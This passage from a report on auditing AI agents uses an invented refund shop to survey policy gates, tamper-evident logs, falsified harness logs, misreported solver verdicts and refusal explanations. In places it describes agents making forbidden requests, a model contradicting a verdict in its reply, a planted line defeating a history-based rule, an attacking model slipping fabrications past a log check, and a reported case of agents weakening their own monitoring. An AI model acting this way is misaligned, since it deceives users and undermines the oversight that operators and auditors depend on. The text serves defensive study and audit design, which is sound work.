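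An auditor can test whether the gate covers every action. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends calling the protected system with the agent's own credentials, and switching the gate off to see whether other programs can still act. The auditor can also list every refund and voucher above 200 euros from the payment and voucher systems and look for a verdict on each. This would reveal the voucher in case 611, which has no matching verdict.

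*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) expresses this comparison as a ratio, the share of risky steps that a monitor scored. In one constructed example, the monitor scored one of three risky steps, and the result listed the two it missed, a transfer and a deletion. Even a ratio of 100 percent would not show whether the scores were right.

### Blocking, advising and checking afterwards

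Even when an action reaches the engine, the verdict may not have controlled it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation, in which a system observes an action and evaluates the rules, from enforcement, in which it blocks or changes the action. A log of verdicts can look the same in both cases. To interpret the line "refund of 450 euros: forbidden, R1", an auditor needs to know when the engine computed the verdict and what the software did with it.

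| Use of the verdict | What she can infer from "forbidden" | What she can infer from "permitted" |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking: the gate obeys it | The gate refused this request by this route | The recorded facts satisfied the rules before the money left |
| Advisory: someone may ignore it | The agent or an employee received a warning, and the shop may have paid anyway | The advice was favourable, and a refusal might have changed nothing |
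| Retrospective: the engine computes it later | The payment broke the rules, if the stored facts are right | The payment satisfied the rules, but nothing would have stopped it otherwise |

Some systems mix these within one set of rules. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives each rule a severity. Depending on the severity, a violation can halt the whole run or block the call and return an error to the agent. For the mildest violations, the system blocks the call and returns a warning, but if the agent's next call is identical, the system treats it as a deliberate override and executes it. An auditor therefore has to know the rule's severity to tell whether a recorded violation was stopped.

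New gates often start in a "shadow" mode, in which the engine computes verdicts on live actions but blocks none of them. *ZeroGate* notes that shadow mode can reveal mapping errors and missing connections but cannot show that the gate prevented anything. If the shop switched from shadow mode to blocking in October and its log doesn't record the mode, September's "forbidden" entries will look like blocked refunds, although the shop paid them. The log should therefore record the mode and the payment system's response for each verdict.

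Blocking can greatly reduce policy violations. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into rules for a gate, then compared the same agent with and without it. On airline tasks, 234 of the 353 calls that changed data (66.3 percent) broke the policy without the gate, compared with 3 of 116 (2.6 percent) with it. On retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The 66.3 percent figure depends on a strict reading of when a customer has confirmed a change, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8 percent. The agent ran on an open model with 26 billion parameters, so a frontier model would probably break the policy less often even without the gate.

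A blocking gate also exposes some encoding errors quickly. The language model in NOMOS turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a draft rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. NOMOS checks draft rules before they reach the gate, and repairs or rejects faulty ones. If this rule had reached the gate, no conversation could have proceeded, and anyone running the system would have noticed within minutes. In an advisory system, the same rule would produce warnings, which people would soon learn to ignore.

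Rules that exist only as text in an agent's instructions are advisory. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a one-page rules file for coding agents with a gate in front of a mock web service. Behind the gate, agents tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. One agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, made every attempt. In 45 runs with a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. Because of a script error, agents with the rules file always ran behind the gate at the boundaries where this comparison was possible, so the study can't show how well the written rules work alone.

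Checks can also be run retrospectively, to apply a new policy to old behaviour. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a language model condenses each stored record of an agent's work into a short ledger. A second language model, not a rule engine, then uses the ledger to judge compliance with later policies without rereading the full record. With 12 billion parameters, this second model did at least as well with ledgers as with full records on all eight sets of policies tested, and significantly better on four. The method failed on policies about the content of messages and when the ledger didn't record who had taken each action.

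### Breaches made of permitted actions

R1 checks each refund separately. If the agent pays a customer 150 euros for the same kettle on each of three days, R1 never fires, and the log contains three correct verdicts of "permitted". The customer has then received 450 euros without a supervisor's approval. To catch this, the engine needs a rule on the total paid per order and a record of earlier payments. That record must include vouchers, or the agent could pay 150 euros in cash and 300 in credit without triggering the rule.

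Many norms depend on history in this way. The *ActPlane* study sampled 38 rules for coding agents, and 18 of them involved more than one event, such as a requirement to run the tests before saving a change. The researchers chose the sample to include both single-event and multi-event rules, so it doesn't show how common multi-event rules are. But it shows that a check with no memory of earlier calls cannot apply some rules that developers write.

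Compliance sometimes depends on where information came from. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be acceptable on its own. Their system, FORGE, records which events could have influenced which others. It marks everything an untrusted document could have influenced as tainted, and everything a confidential file could have influenced as sensitive. One rule then blocks any outgoing email that carries both marks. Because FORGE tracks possible influence, it may also block an email that contains nothing from the file.

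A rule that checks for earlier events is only as reliable as the record of those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from existing security tests. Each rule required an earlier approval for a risky type of action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks on agents in one collection, but also 29.3 percent of its harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 79.2 percent of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged every risky action and gave the same verdicts as a simple list of forbidden words would have.

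The timing of the flags gives a rough idea of what a live gate could have prevented. In 52.4 percent of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7 percent it fired at that call. But Kekatos and colleagues only replayed recordings, so they couldn't tell what an agent would have tried next, and case 611 shows that an agent may try another action.

An attacker can also forge the history. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that accepted a payee if the name had appeared earlier in the run, and found that one planted line of text defeated it in 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting the name only from the lookup that was supposed to supply it closed this gap without losing detections or adding false alarms. At the shop, confirmation that a supervisor approved a refund therefore has to come from the order database, not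 from a customer's email.

### From the verdict to the answer

NOMOS governs tool calls and excludes what the agent tells the customer. Most gates have this limit. Even when a gate correctly refuses a refund, a language model writes the message telling the customer, and the gate does not check that message.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide such a system into three steps:

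1. **Formalization:** a language model translates a question into a logical formula.
2. **Decision:** a solver decides the formula and returns a verdict with a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program can check.
3. **Narration:** a language model turns the verdict into an answer for the user.

The certificate covers only the second step. It guarantees that the verdict is correct for the formula, but not that the formula matches the question or that the model then reports the verdict accurately.

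Huang and Deng distinguish the verdict that the model restates in its final answer from the conclusion that it draws. For example, a shop's reply might read, "The system's verdict was 'forbidden'. Your 450 euros will arrive on Friday." This reply restates the verdict correctly but wrongly says that the money will arrive.

A monitor that compares the restated verdict with the engine's can't catch this. Whether the reply is misleading or honest, the monitor receives "forbidden" from both the engine and the reply, so it accepts both replies. The check in which a host program looks for the engine's decision word in the reply has the same weakness, even if the decision has its own field.

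A monitor that only checks whether the reply is internally consistent misses a different error. The model can misreport the verdict and then draw a conclusion that matches the misreport, as in "The verdict was 'permitted', so your money will arrive on Friday" when the verdict was not "permitted". To catch every reversal, a monitor has to compare the reply's conclusion with the one that follows from the engine's verdict. But by then it has already worked out the correct conclusion, and the software could simply print it, which is Huang and Deng's remedy. If the formula was right, the printed conclusion is right too, whatever the model writes around it.

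Huang and Deng's experiments suggest that reversals are rare under ordinary conditions. They found four in 240 cases, all from Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest performer among five small open models on this test. Reversals became common when the model's context contained hostile text. Huang and Deng didn't test frontier models, so four in 240 is not an estimate for current products. The remedy is easy enough to be worthwhile even if the true rate is far lower.

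Printing the answer from the verdict works only for the part that the verdict determines. The shop can print "refund refused" from a verdict of "forbidden", but a customer will also want to know why, and what she could do about it.

### True reasons that don't help

American public housing rules bar a family whose net assets exceed $100,000 and, separately, a family that owns a suitable home. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), the model Gemma-4-12B explained a refusal to a family barred by both rules but mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation. A family that acted on it by bringing its assets below the limit and reapplying would be refused again because of the home.

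Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if changing the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval without changing what the person is asking for. The test is whether the explanation cites at least one changeable fact from each independent reason for the refusal, where a reason is a set of facts that is enough to cause it. Here the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails. If all the reasons had a fact in common, citing one complete reason would be enough.

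This makes it possible to predict from the rules alone where short explanations will fail. Arunkumar encoded seven rule systems, covering access to documents and software, food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, no single reason was enough to explain the refusal in at least 95 percent of the possible cases where a refusal had several reasons. These percentages are based on all combinations of facts, not on real applicants, but refusals with several reasons are easy to construct under benefit rules because each disqualifying condition applies independently.

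Twenty language models then received the rules, a request and the decision, and wrote short explanations. When a refusal had several reasons, explanations from open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters had recourse validity in 23 to 70 percent of cases, compared with 92 to 99 percent for the five frontier models. The frontier models' average was 84 percent when there were four or more reasons. For an organisation that uses a frontier model, this failure is therefore uncommon overall but more likely for people refused for four or more reasons.

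Whether an explanation cited a true reason predicted its recourse validity (whether acting on it would get the request approved) no better than a coin toss, so checking that the reasons are true doesn't detect invalid recourse. When Arunkumar asked three language models to rate the correctness of the explanations, they gave 84 to 89 percent of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. One of the three, GPT-6 Luna, did very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. An auditor who reviews refusal letters should ask that question too.

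The simplest improvement was to ask the model for every rule that caused the refusal. This raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had scored below 90 percent, but by at most 5 points for the frontier models. Giving the model the complete list of reasons worked better, bringing three small models to an average of 95 percent. A hybrid system can supply this list because its engine can compute it. But if the engine stops at the first rule that forbids the request, its log and its explanation will both be incomplete.

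Recourse validity is also a generous standard, since an explanation can cite the right facts and still recommend the wrong change. Arunkumar asked three small models what the person should change, then applied their suggestions to the request. The rules allowed the revised request in only 17 to 21 percent of cases. Some people can't obtain approval at all. In the three benefit systems, 45 to 86 percent of refusals with several reasons rested on facts the applicant couldn't change, such as citizenship. The study didn't measure whether the models' answers made this clear to applicants.

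### Checking benefit notices against the statute

A public office may also need to know whether the stated reason for a refusal agrees with the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The system examines the notice the applicant receives, so it works the same way whether a caseworker, a rule engine or a language model made the decision.

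OpenAI's o1 first translates the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each stored with its citation. It then translates the agency's explanation into the same vocabulary, while scripts extract the household's circumstances from the record of an appeal. A solver tests whether the law, the facts, the explanation and the outcome are consistent. If they aren't, it returns a small group of conflicting rules, whose citations identify the provisions involved.

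In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit for a household of one. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the provision on gross income.

The full test used 50 appeal cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and paired each case with a twin that had the opposite outcome. The solver correctly classified 90 percent of the originals and twins in the student status group and all of them in the other four groups. It was less accurate at naming the provision at fault, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

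These results are weaker evidence than they look. An agency is unlikely to approve a household after writing that its income is too high, and such a blunt contradiction is easy to find. Errors in real notices are more likely to be outdated limits or missing exceptions, and the test did not deliberately include errors of that kind. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that their method reveals violations in explanations that seem reasonable to readers, but they created the violations they tested.

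A failed check shows that the stated reason cannot justify the decision under the encoded rules. The decision may still be right for a reason that the notice doesn't give, so the applicant has grounds to demand a proper justification, but not yet proof that she is owed benefits. The check could also fail because o1 mistranslated the regulation or the notice.

A passed check establishes less, because the solver looks only for contradictions. Gemma's explanation to the family seeking public housing would probably pass, because their assets did exceed the limit and the limit did bar them. But the family would still not know about the second rule.

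## Whether the log can serve as evidence

An auditor who compares a payment with a verdict, or a refusal letter with the law, relies on records. Premise 4 requires those records to be intact, complete and detailed enough for her to answer her question. These requirements are separate, because an intact log may be missing half the events, and a log that lists every event may still omit the one detail that decides a dispute.

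### How a hash chain works

The usual protection against later changes is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. To add case 417 to a chain, the shop's software does the following:

1. It writes the entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same text.
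2. It joins that text to the hash of entry 416 and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It stores the result beside entry 417 and uses it again when it hashes entry 418.

In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation.

Suppose an employee later changes the amount in case 417 from 450 euros to 150, so that the refund seems to need no approval. The stored hash no longer matches the entry. If he replaces that hash as well, the hash for case 418 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the first mismatch.

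But an employee who controls the whole log can also recompute every later hash so that the chain still verifies. An auditor can detect this only if somebody else holds a copy of one of the original later hashes, known as a checkpoint. With digital signatures, the shop signs its entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. This prevents an intruder without the key from forging an entry, but the shop can still sign a rewritten chain.

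In their Auditable Agents framework, Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity as 0 (no protection), 1 (append-only storage), 2 (hash chains) or 3 (signatures). Against a dishonest operator, an outside checkpoint matters more than the step from hash chains to signatures. Delay is a poor reason to omit hash chains or signatures. In one gate that Nian and colleagues describe, checking a tool call and writing a signed, chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

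Neither protection makes an entry true, so a chain would also preserve the false report in case 417.

### Entries that never reached the chain

If the newest entries disappear, the remaining hashes still match and the chain is just shorter. Some designers don't try to solve this problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which publishes proof of its log on a blockchain, lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal".

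*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example close to the shop's. A gate permits a refund of 450 dollars and the agent pays it. Moments later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. The auditor finds no record of the refund and no sign that one is missing.

Shaw tested a decision service that prevents this by storing each verdict on disk before answering the agent. If it can't store the verdict, it gives none. The software on the agent's side then either refuses the action or, under a looser setting, allows it and marks that no verdict existed. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected the service's components in 13 ways and compared 155,946 requests with the chain. Every verdict a client received was in the chain exactly once.

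As a control, Shaw changed one setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it was safely on disk. Over five runs, crashes then lost seven verdicts that clients had already received, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed verification.

The clean result comes from five runs for each kind of fault on one laptop, so it does not establish a failure rate. Shaw also assumed that the operator was honest and that every action reached the service, so the voucher in case 611 would have been missing from this chain as well. Other products offer weaker guarantees. According to Shaw, Open Policy Agent holds its decision logs in a memory buffer, uploads them periodically, and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full.

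The chain can also contain verdicts on actions that never happened. The service recorded 287 verdicts that never reached the client, and another 4,548 that arrived after the client software's two-second time limit. Under the strict setting, the software would already have refused those late actions. A "permitted" verdict therefore doesn't prove to an auditor that a payment was made. The auditor should also check which setting was in use, because the product's default is looser.

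### A log written by the system under audit

The logging software discussed so far sometimes lost entries, but it was not set up to falsify the log. An agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

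Logs also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the harness dropped replies because they contained multiple calls or an invalid argument. Dai and colleagues also had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

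Careful reading is a poor substitute for such a record. The researchers made one change in each of 115 logs and asked three models and a panel of people whether each version had been altered.

| Reader | Called altered logs altered | Called unaltered logs altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

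Gemini found the most changes, but it also accused two honest logs in five.

A second log worked much better. The researchers used a program that the harness couldn't control to record all traffic to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. They compared this log with the harness's own. The harness had left out any item that appeared only in the second log, and had invented or altered any item that appeared only in its own. With rules fixed before the runs, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. It also caught all 28 falsified runs.

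The second log also has gaps. When a harness falsely reported, both to the model and in its own log, that a failed test had passed, the recorded traffic contained the same false report. Only the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded, revealed the failure. An attacking model with access to the rules got 35 fabrications past the original check by reusing genuine sentences, although a stricter version caught every attempt in the next round. The operator could also rewrite the second log. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model vendor's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the log.

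In the shop's case, an outside log could confirm that the model had labeled the kettle dangerous, but not that the kettle was dangerous. The log would still be worth having, because operators can be careless or dishonest and agents can interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's own monitoring of them.

### Stating a claim that records can settle

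Companies often promise that a person approves every important action, without saying which records would prove it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it names four things:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
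4. the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

Zhao borrows this from professional assurance work, where an auditor checks, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is supported if they show that the system captured every covered action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

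Zhao illustrates the method with records invented for teaching; no agent ran. In the example, a firm has an agent that summarises files and emails documents, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before such an email is sent. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. An authorization server issues and logs the grants, a mail gateway logs the deliveries, and the agent keeps its own log.

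| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Settings that list the agent's tools and include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | Three logs that agree on one email, with an earlier grant for that recipient and attachment | This email complied |
| C | A delivered email, a confirmation logged by the agent's chat window, and no grant in the server's complete log | This email broke P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
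| D | An agent's entry that names no grant, from an hour whose server log the firm lost while moving its storage | This email is undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | The fourth email is undecidable |

In State C, the user may well have wanted to send the email, but the confirmation doesn't count because P-7 requires a grant and the agent's own interface generated the confirmation. In State E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which happened, the auditor would need another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway.

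The rewritten claim is also weaker than what the firm told its customers. It excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a batch of documents at once. These limits make the claim checkable, but a firm that proves it shouldn't keep advertising the broader one.

Zhao derives three conditions for a verdict of "supported". The first is coverage, which in practice requires someone other than the agent and its operators to record every relevant action. Second, an independent record must tie each approval to the details of the action, here the recipient and the attachment, so an approval to "send email" would not be enough. Third, the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity.

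The proofs compare two possible histories. In both, the agent's log lists emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant, but in the second the agent also sent email *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log can't tell which history occurred. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signing the log doesn't help, because *c* is not among the signed entries. The same argument applies to approvals. If only the audited party recorded an approval, its log could be identical in a history where nobody approved anything.

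A firm's claim that it complied is therefore much easier to disprove than to support. One email and a complete log of grants can disprove a claim about a whole month, while an honest firm with a poor second record can't prove that it complied.

The proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. That is reasonable for violations, since few firms forge evidence against themselves, but the harness that Dai and colleagues altered did invent entries. Zhao has not tried the method on real auditors and proposes a test in which researchers plant violations and then delete records.

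The shop could use the method for part of its refund norm. Its claim would cover refunds and vouchers above 200 euros in October 2026. The payment and voucher systems would supply the actions, and a separate team's log would supply the supervisors' approvals. The auditor could use these records to check whether each payment had an approval, but not whether a product was dangerous. Zhao's method leaves out rules that depend on meaning in this way. To check that, the auditor could only list the payments that relied on R2 and have a person read the messages.

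### Complete records that still give no answer

Even a full set of intact records may lack the information needed to answer a particular question. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) contains 64 synthetic cases with questions such as who acted, on what authority and under which policy. A test that accepted any trace as sufficient evidence overclaimed in 75 percent of cases, and one that accepted any ledger did so in 50 percent. A method that examined each property separately never overclaimed, but its average accuracy was about 56 percent. Solozobov constructed the defects and the correct answers himself, so these rates don't estimate how bad real logs are.

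A record can pass an automatic format check and still be inadequate as evidence. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each with one defect. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were empty. Brandes concludes that software can check whether a record follows the format, but a reader has to judge whether its answers are specific enough to use, and only outside evidence can establish that they are true.

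Brandes also looked at 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the count is rough. Explicit rules would help here, because a derivation shows which rule applied and which facts satisfied it, though not why a model reported those facts.

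*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets two further requirements for using a record to answer a yes-or-no legal question about specific events. The record must type the events, meaning mark them with the categories that the law uses. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as which message derived from which document. The first two columns of the table below summarise Janssen's four examples, and the third applies them to the log of a rule engine.

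| Question | What the record must contain | Would a rule engine's log contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | The category of the data and whether the channel led outside | Yes, if a rule tests both |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had the authority, and how much time they had | Rarely, because the time available is seldom a condition of a rule |
| Did an information barrier hold? | The two sides of the barrier, and whether what was sent derived from what was read | Only if the engine tracks earlier events |
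| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The grant, its scope, any revocation and the times | Yes, if a rule tests them and the log keeps their values |

The information barrier is the hardest of these. In Janssen's example, agent A may read a deal room, a store of confidential documents about a planned transaction. Agent B works for the same organisation and may write to its trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and there is a breach only if something A read in the deal room ends up in B's message. A plain log of the two actions is the same in either case. An auditor can tell whether there was a breach only if the record marks the deal room and the trading desk as opposite sides of the barrier and links the reading to the message.

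A log based on explicit norms records the types of facts better than a plain action log does. To apply R2, the shop's engine needs a fact in the norm's terms, so its log contains "product dangerous: yes" where a plain log would have only an email and a payment. But the engine assigns types only to facts that its rules use. The log in case 502 had no entry about returned products because the encoded rules omitted them. A language model often assigns the type, and in case 417 it assigned the wrong one.

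Explicit norms help less when compliance depends on how separate actions are related. A derivation links facts to a verdict, but it doesn't link a document that one agent read to a message that another agent sent. An engine that checks each action separately would therefore log two correct verdicts of "permitted" even though the information barrier had failed. FORGE, the system of Palumbo and colleagues, comes much closer to capturing these links because it records which events could have influenced which others. No such system would detect an employee who reads a deal-room document on one screen and types its contents into another.

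Janssen claims only that the two features are necessary. He writes that the criterion "buys legibility, not truthfulness", since a well-typed record can still be false or incomplete. His argument for the criterion is nearly true by definition, because no one can use a record to answer a question that depends on information the record lacks. The open questions are whether real logs lack that information and whether experts fail without it. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if deployed logs already had both features.

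Janssen has designed an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of experts in data protection, audit and related fields would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would get plain logs, one would also get the links between events, and one would get both links and legal types. If the panel with plain logs did as well on questions about relations as the panel with links and legal types, the criterion would be false or trivial. In July 2026 he had not recruited the panels, and he appears to have published no results since.

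### Decisions spread over several agents

Reconstruction is even harder when several agents share a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six kinds of evidence that a decision should leave, including its context, logic and thresholds, and any intervention by someone with authority. It then assesses how many of these each type of system produces through its normal operation.

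| Type of system | Share of the six produced automatically |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.83 |
| Learned model combined with rules | 0.50 |
| Learned model with a human reviewer | 0.17 |
| Several agents that delegate to one another | 0.00 |

These are one researcher's judgements about designs, not measurements of running systems. His combined system is a fraud detector in which rules compare a model's risk score with a threshold, not a language model that reads emails. The ranking still supports part of the designers' promise, because the rules are why the combined system ranks above the learned model with a human reviewer.

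Solozobov adds that false inputs can escape notice in all four types. If stale data lowers a fraudulent transaction's risk score from 0.85 to 0.62, the score falls below the threshold for review. The transaction's record then looks like that of any safe transaction, so nobody investigates it.

The zero for delegating agents has several causes. If the shop splits its refund agent into a coordinator, a reader and a payer, no single step contains the whole decision. Each agent keeps its own log, perhaps with no shared case number, and discards its working text when it finishes. The coordinator has the authority to order the refund but never reads the email, while the reader describes the kettle as dangerous but has no information about what will follow.

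Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, the limits of its authority, the constraints it checked and an identifier that links its task to the one it came from. He expects this to make four of the six kinds of evidence at least partly recoverable, but only if every agent keeps these records. A shop that rents an agent from a vendor may be unable to require them. A rule engine in front of the payment tool would still produce a clear verdict at one point in the chain, though the facts behind that verdict would come from earlier agents.

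In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) start from the less trusting assumption that the record is "produced by the suspects". They propose placing recorders outside the agents' control at five points: calls to a model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers the entries on its channel consecutively, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. The numbering cannot reveal activity on channels without a recorder. If a recorder is part of the deception, only records from another organisation can expose the inconsistency.

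Sardianos and colleagues also want to measure how far a harm came from the combination of agents. Investigators would replay the recorded run with some agents removed and estimate how much less likely the harm becomes. If v(S) is that drop for a set of agents S, and A is the set of all of them, the measure is

ρ = (v(A) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(A).

Suppose the shop has two interchangeable payers, either of which would have paid the wrong refund. Removing one changes nothing, so each scores 0. Removing both prevents the payment, so v(A) is 1 and ρ is 1. Neither payer was decisive alone, but together they caused the harm. If the refund instead needed both a reader and a payer, removing either would prevent it, so each would score 1 and ρ would be (1 − 2) / 1, or −1. The method needs a recording good enough to replay, including the model versions and every tool's response, so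 it can't make up for a poor log.

When the logs are gone, investigators can sometimes still tell which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. With four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, to the right agent. In a harsher test that stripped out every agent's identifier, it was right only 21 to 25 percent of the time, while other methods reached at most about 4 percent. The signal has to be in place before something goes wrong. An auditor might use it to identify the agent that called the kettle dangerous, but couldn't use it to find out whether a supervisor had approved the refund.

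## Cases in which explicit rules gave only apparent transparency

A log can be intact and complete and still not show an auditor whether a norm had any effect. Suppose the shop adds a "policy check" field to every entry, and its software writes "passed" there after each refund without checking the refund against any rule. The field is an example of apparent transparency, meaning a record that looks like an explanation or a control but would read the same if the organisation had ignored the norm.

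An auditor can test for apparent transparency by changing the fact that supposedly mattered and checking whether the record or the outcome changes. For example, the auditor could submit a refund of 450 euros for a safe kettle, once with a supervisor's approval and once without. If the field reads "passed" both times, it carries no information. If it changes to "failed" but the shop pays anyway, the record is informative but the check does not control the payment. The auditor must change something the norm treats as decisive. Lowering the amount from 450 to 400 euros should make no difference, so an unchanged result would be uninformative.

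Some records described earlier fail this test. A model's report of a solver run can look the same whether or not a solver ran, and a reply can restate a verdict correctly and then give the opposite outcome.

### Checks and policies that may have no effect

Handschuh and colleagues name five failure patterns that recur in working systems. They took most of the patterns from jury assessments at a hackathon in October 2026. Each pattern resembles a sound design, which is why it passes review. They do not report how often each pattern occurs, and faults in hackathon prototypes are a poor guide to how common the same faults are in finished products.

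In the "Decorative Check" pattern, the software computes and records a check, but nothing depends on the result. Examples are a confidence score that is only logged and a validation whose failure doesn't stop the action. The line "quote found: yes" in case 417 would be decorative if no acceptance rule used it. An auditor can test this by giving the engine a stored answer with an invented quote. If R2 still fires, the quote check has no effect.

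This fault can be fixed by having an acceptance rule use the result of every check. Explicit rules also make the fault easy to find without running any cases. Handschuh and colleagues generate diagrams with arrows from each stored value to the rules that use it, and a check with no outgoing arrow has no effect on the decision.

A check that never rejects anything may still work. In a pilot study, a language model reviewed 20 changes to sets of rules three times each, and explicit rules kept a remark only if its quotation appeared in the written reasons for the change. All 34 remarks quoted those reasons correctly, so the check removed none. It would have removed a false quotation, because a rule used the check's result. But the log would look the same if no rule had used that result, so only planting a false quotation would show whether the check works.

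A policy that exists only as sentences in a prompt can also give only apparent transparency. If the shop logged the full refund policy beside every payment, each entry would appear to cite the rule behind the payment, even when the payment broke the policy. To fix this, Handschuh and colleagues propose having a model draft executable rules from the policy, having a person adopt them, and putting into the prompt only what the model needs for its current step.

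### The host that rewrote the judge's answers

In a "Silent Rule Override", code outside the rules changes an answer before the rules receive it. The outcome may be right, but the derivation leaves out the step that decided it.

Handschuh and colleagues found an example when they checked the code of a comparison system built for the hackathon. It used a language model as a judge, which had to say whether an answer met a criterion by replying "yes", "no" or "unclear". Before the host program stored the judge's reply as a receipt, one of its functions could rewrite it:

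| What came back from the judge | What the host could store |
|---|---|
| "Yes", but a text pattern classed the answer under review as vague | "No" |
| "Unclear" | "Yes" or "no", depending on the text pattern |
| Nothing, because the model was unreachable | "Yes" |

Only the rewritten verdict reached the rules. The change was recorded only in a note in the free-text reason, which no rule used. A derivation that began with "judge: yes" could therefore mean that the model had approved the answer, that it had been unsure and a text pattern had decided the verdict, or that it had been offline. The rules may have been correct, and replaying them on the stored receipts would have produced the same verdict.

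An auditor could expose this fault by disconnecting the model and submitting a case. If the system still records the judge's approval, its earlier approvals do not show that the judge read anything. Checking the rules would not reveal the fault, because it was in the host. Another hackathon entry had a similar fault: when it could not parse a reply, it logged the reply as "clean".

Changing "yes" to "no" is less dangerous because it only makes the system stricter, but it still hides what decided the case. The fix is to store the judge's original reply and write the correction as a rule that takes that reply as input. The correction then appears in the derivation, where a reviewer can question it.

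Handschuh and colleagues recommend their "Fail-Safe Union" for corrections that can only tighten a result. The designer ranks possible outcomes, such as releasing, holding or blocking a payment, by how cautious they are. The rules and the model each produce a verdict, and the strictest one applies. A missing or unreadable reply counts as "hold", so payments stop when the model is offline. The record names every source that produced the deciding verdict.

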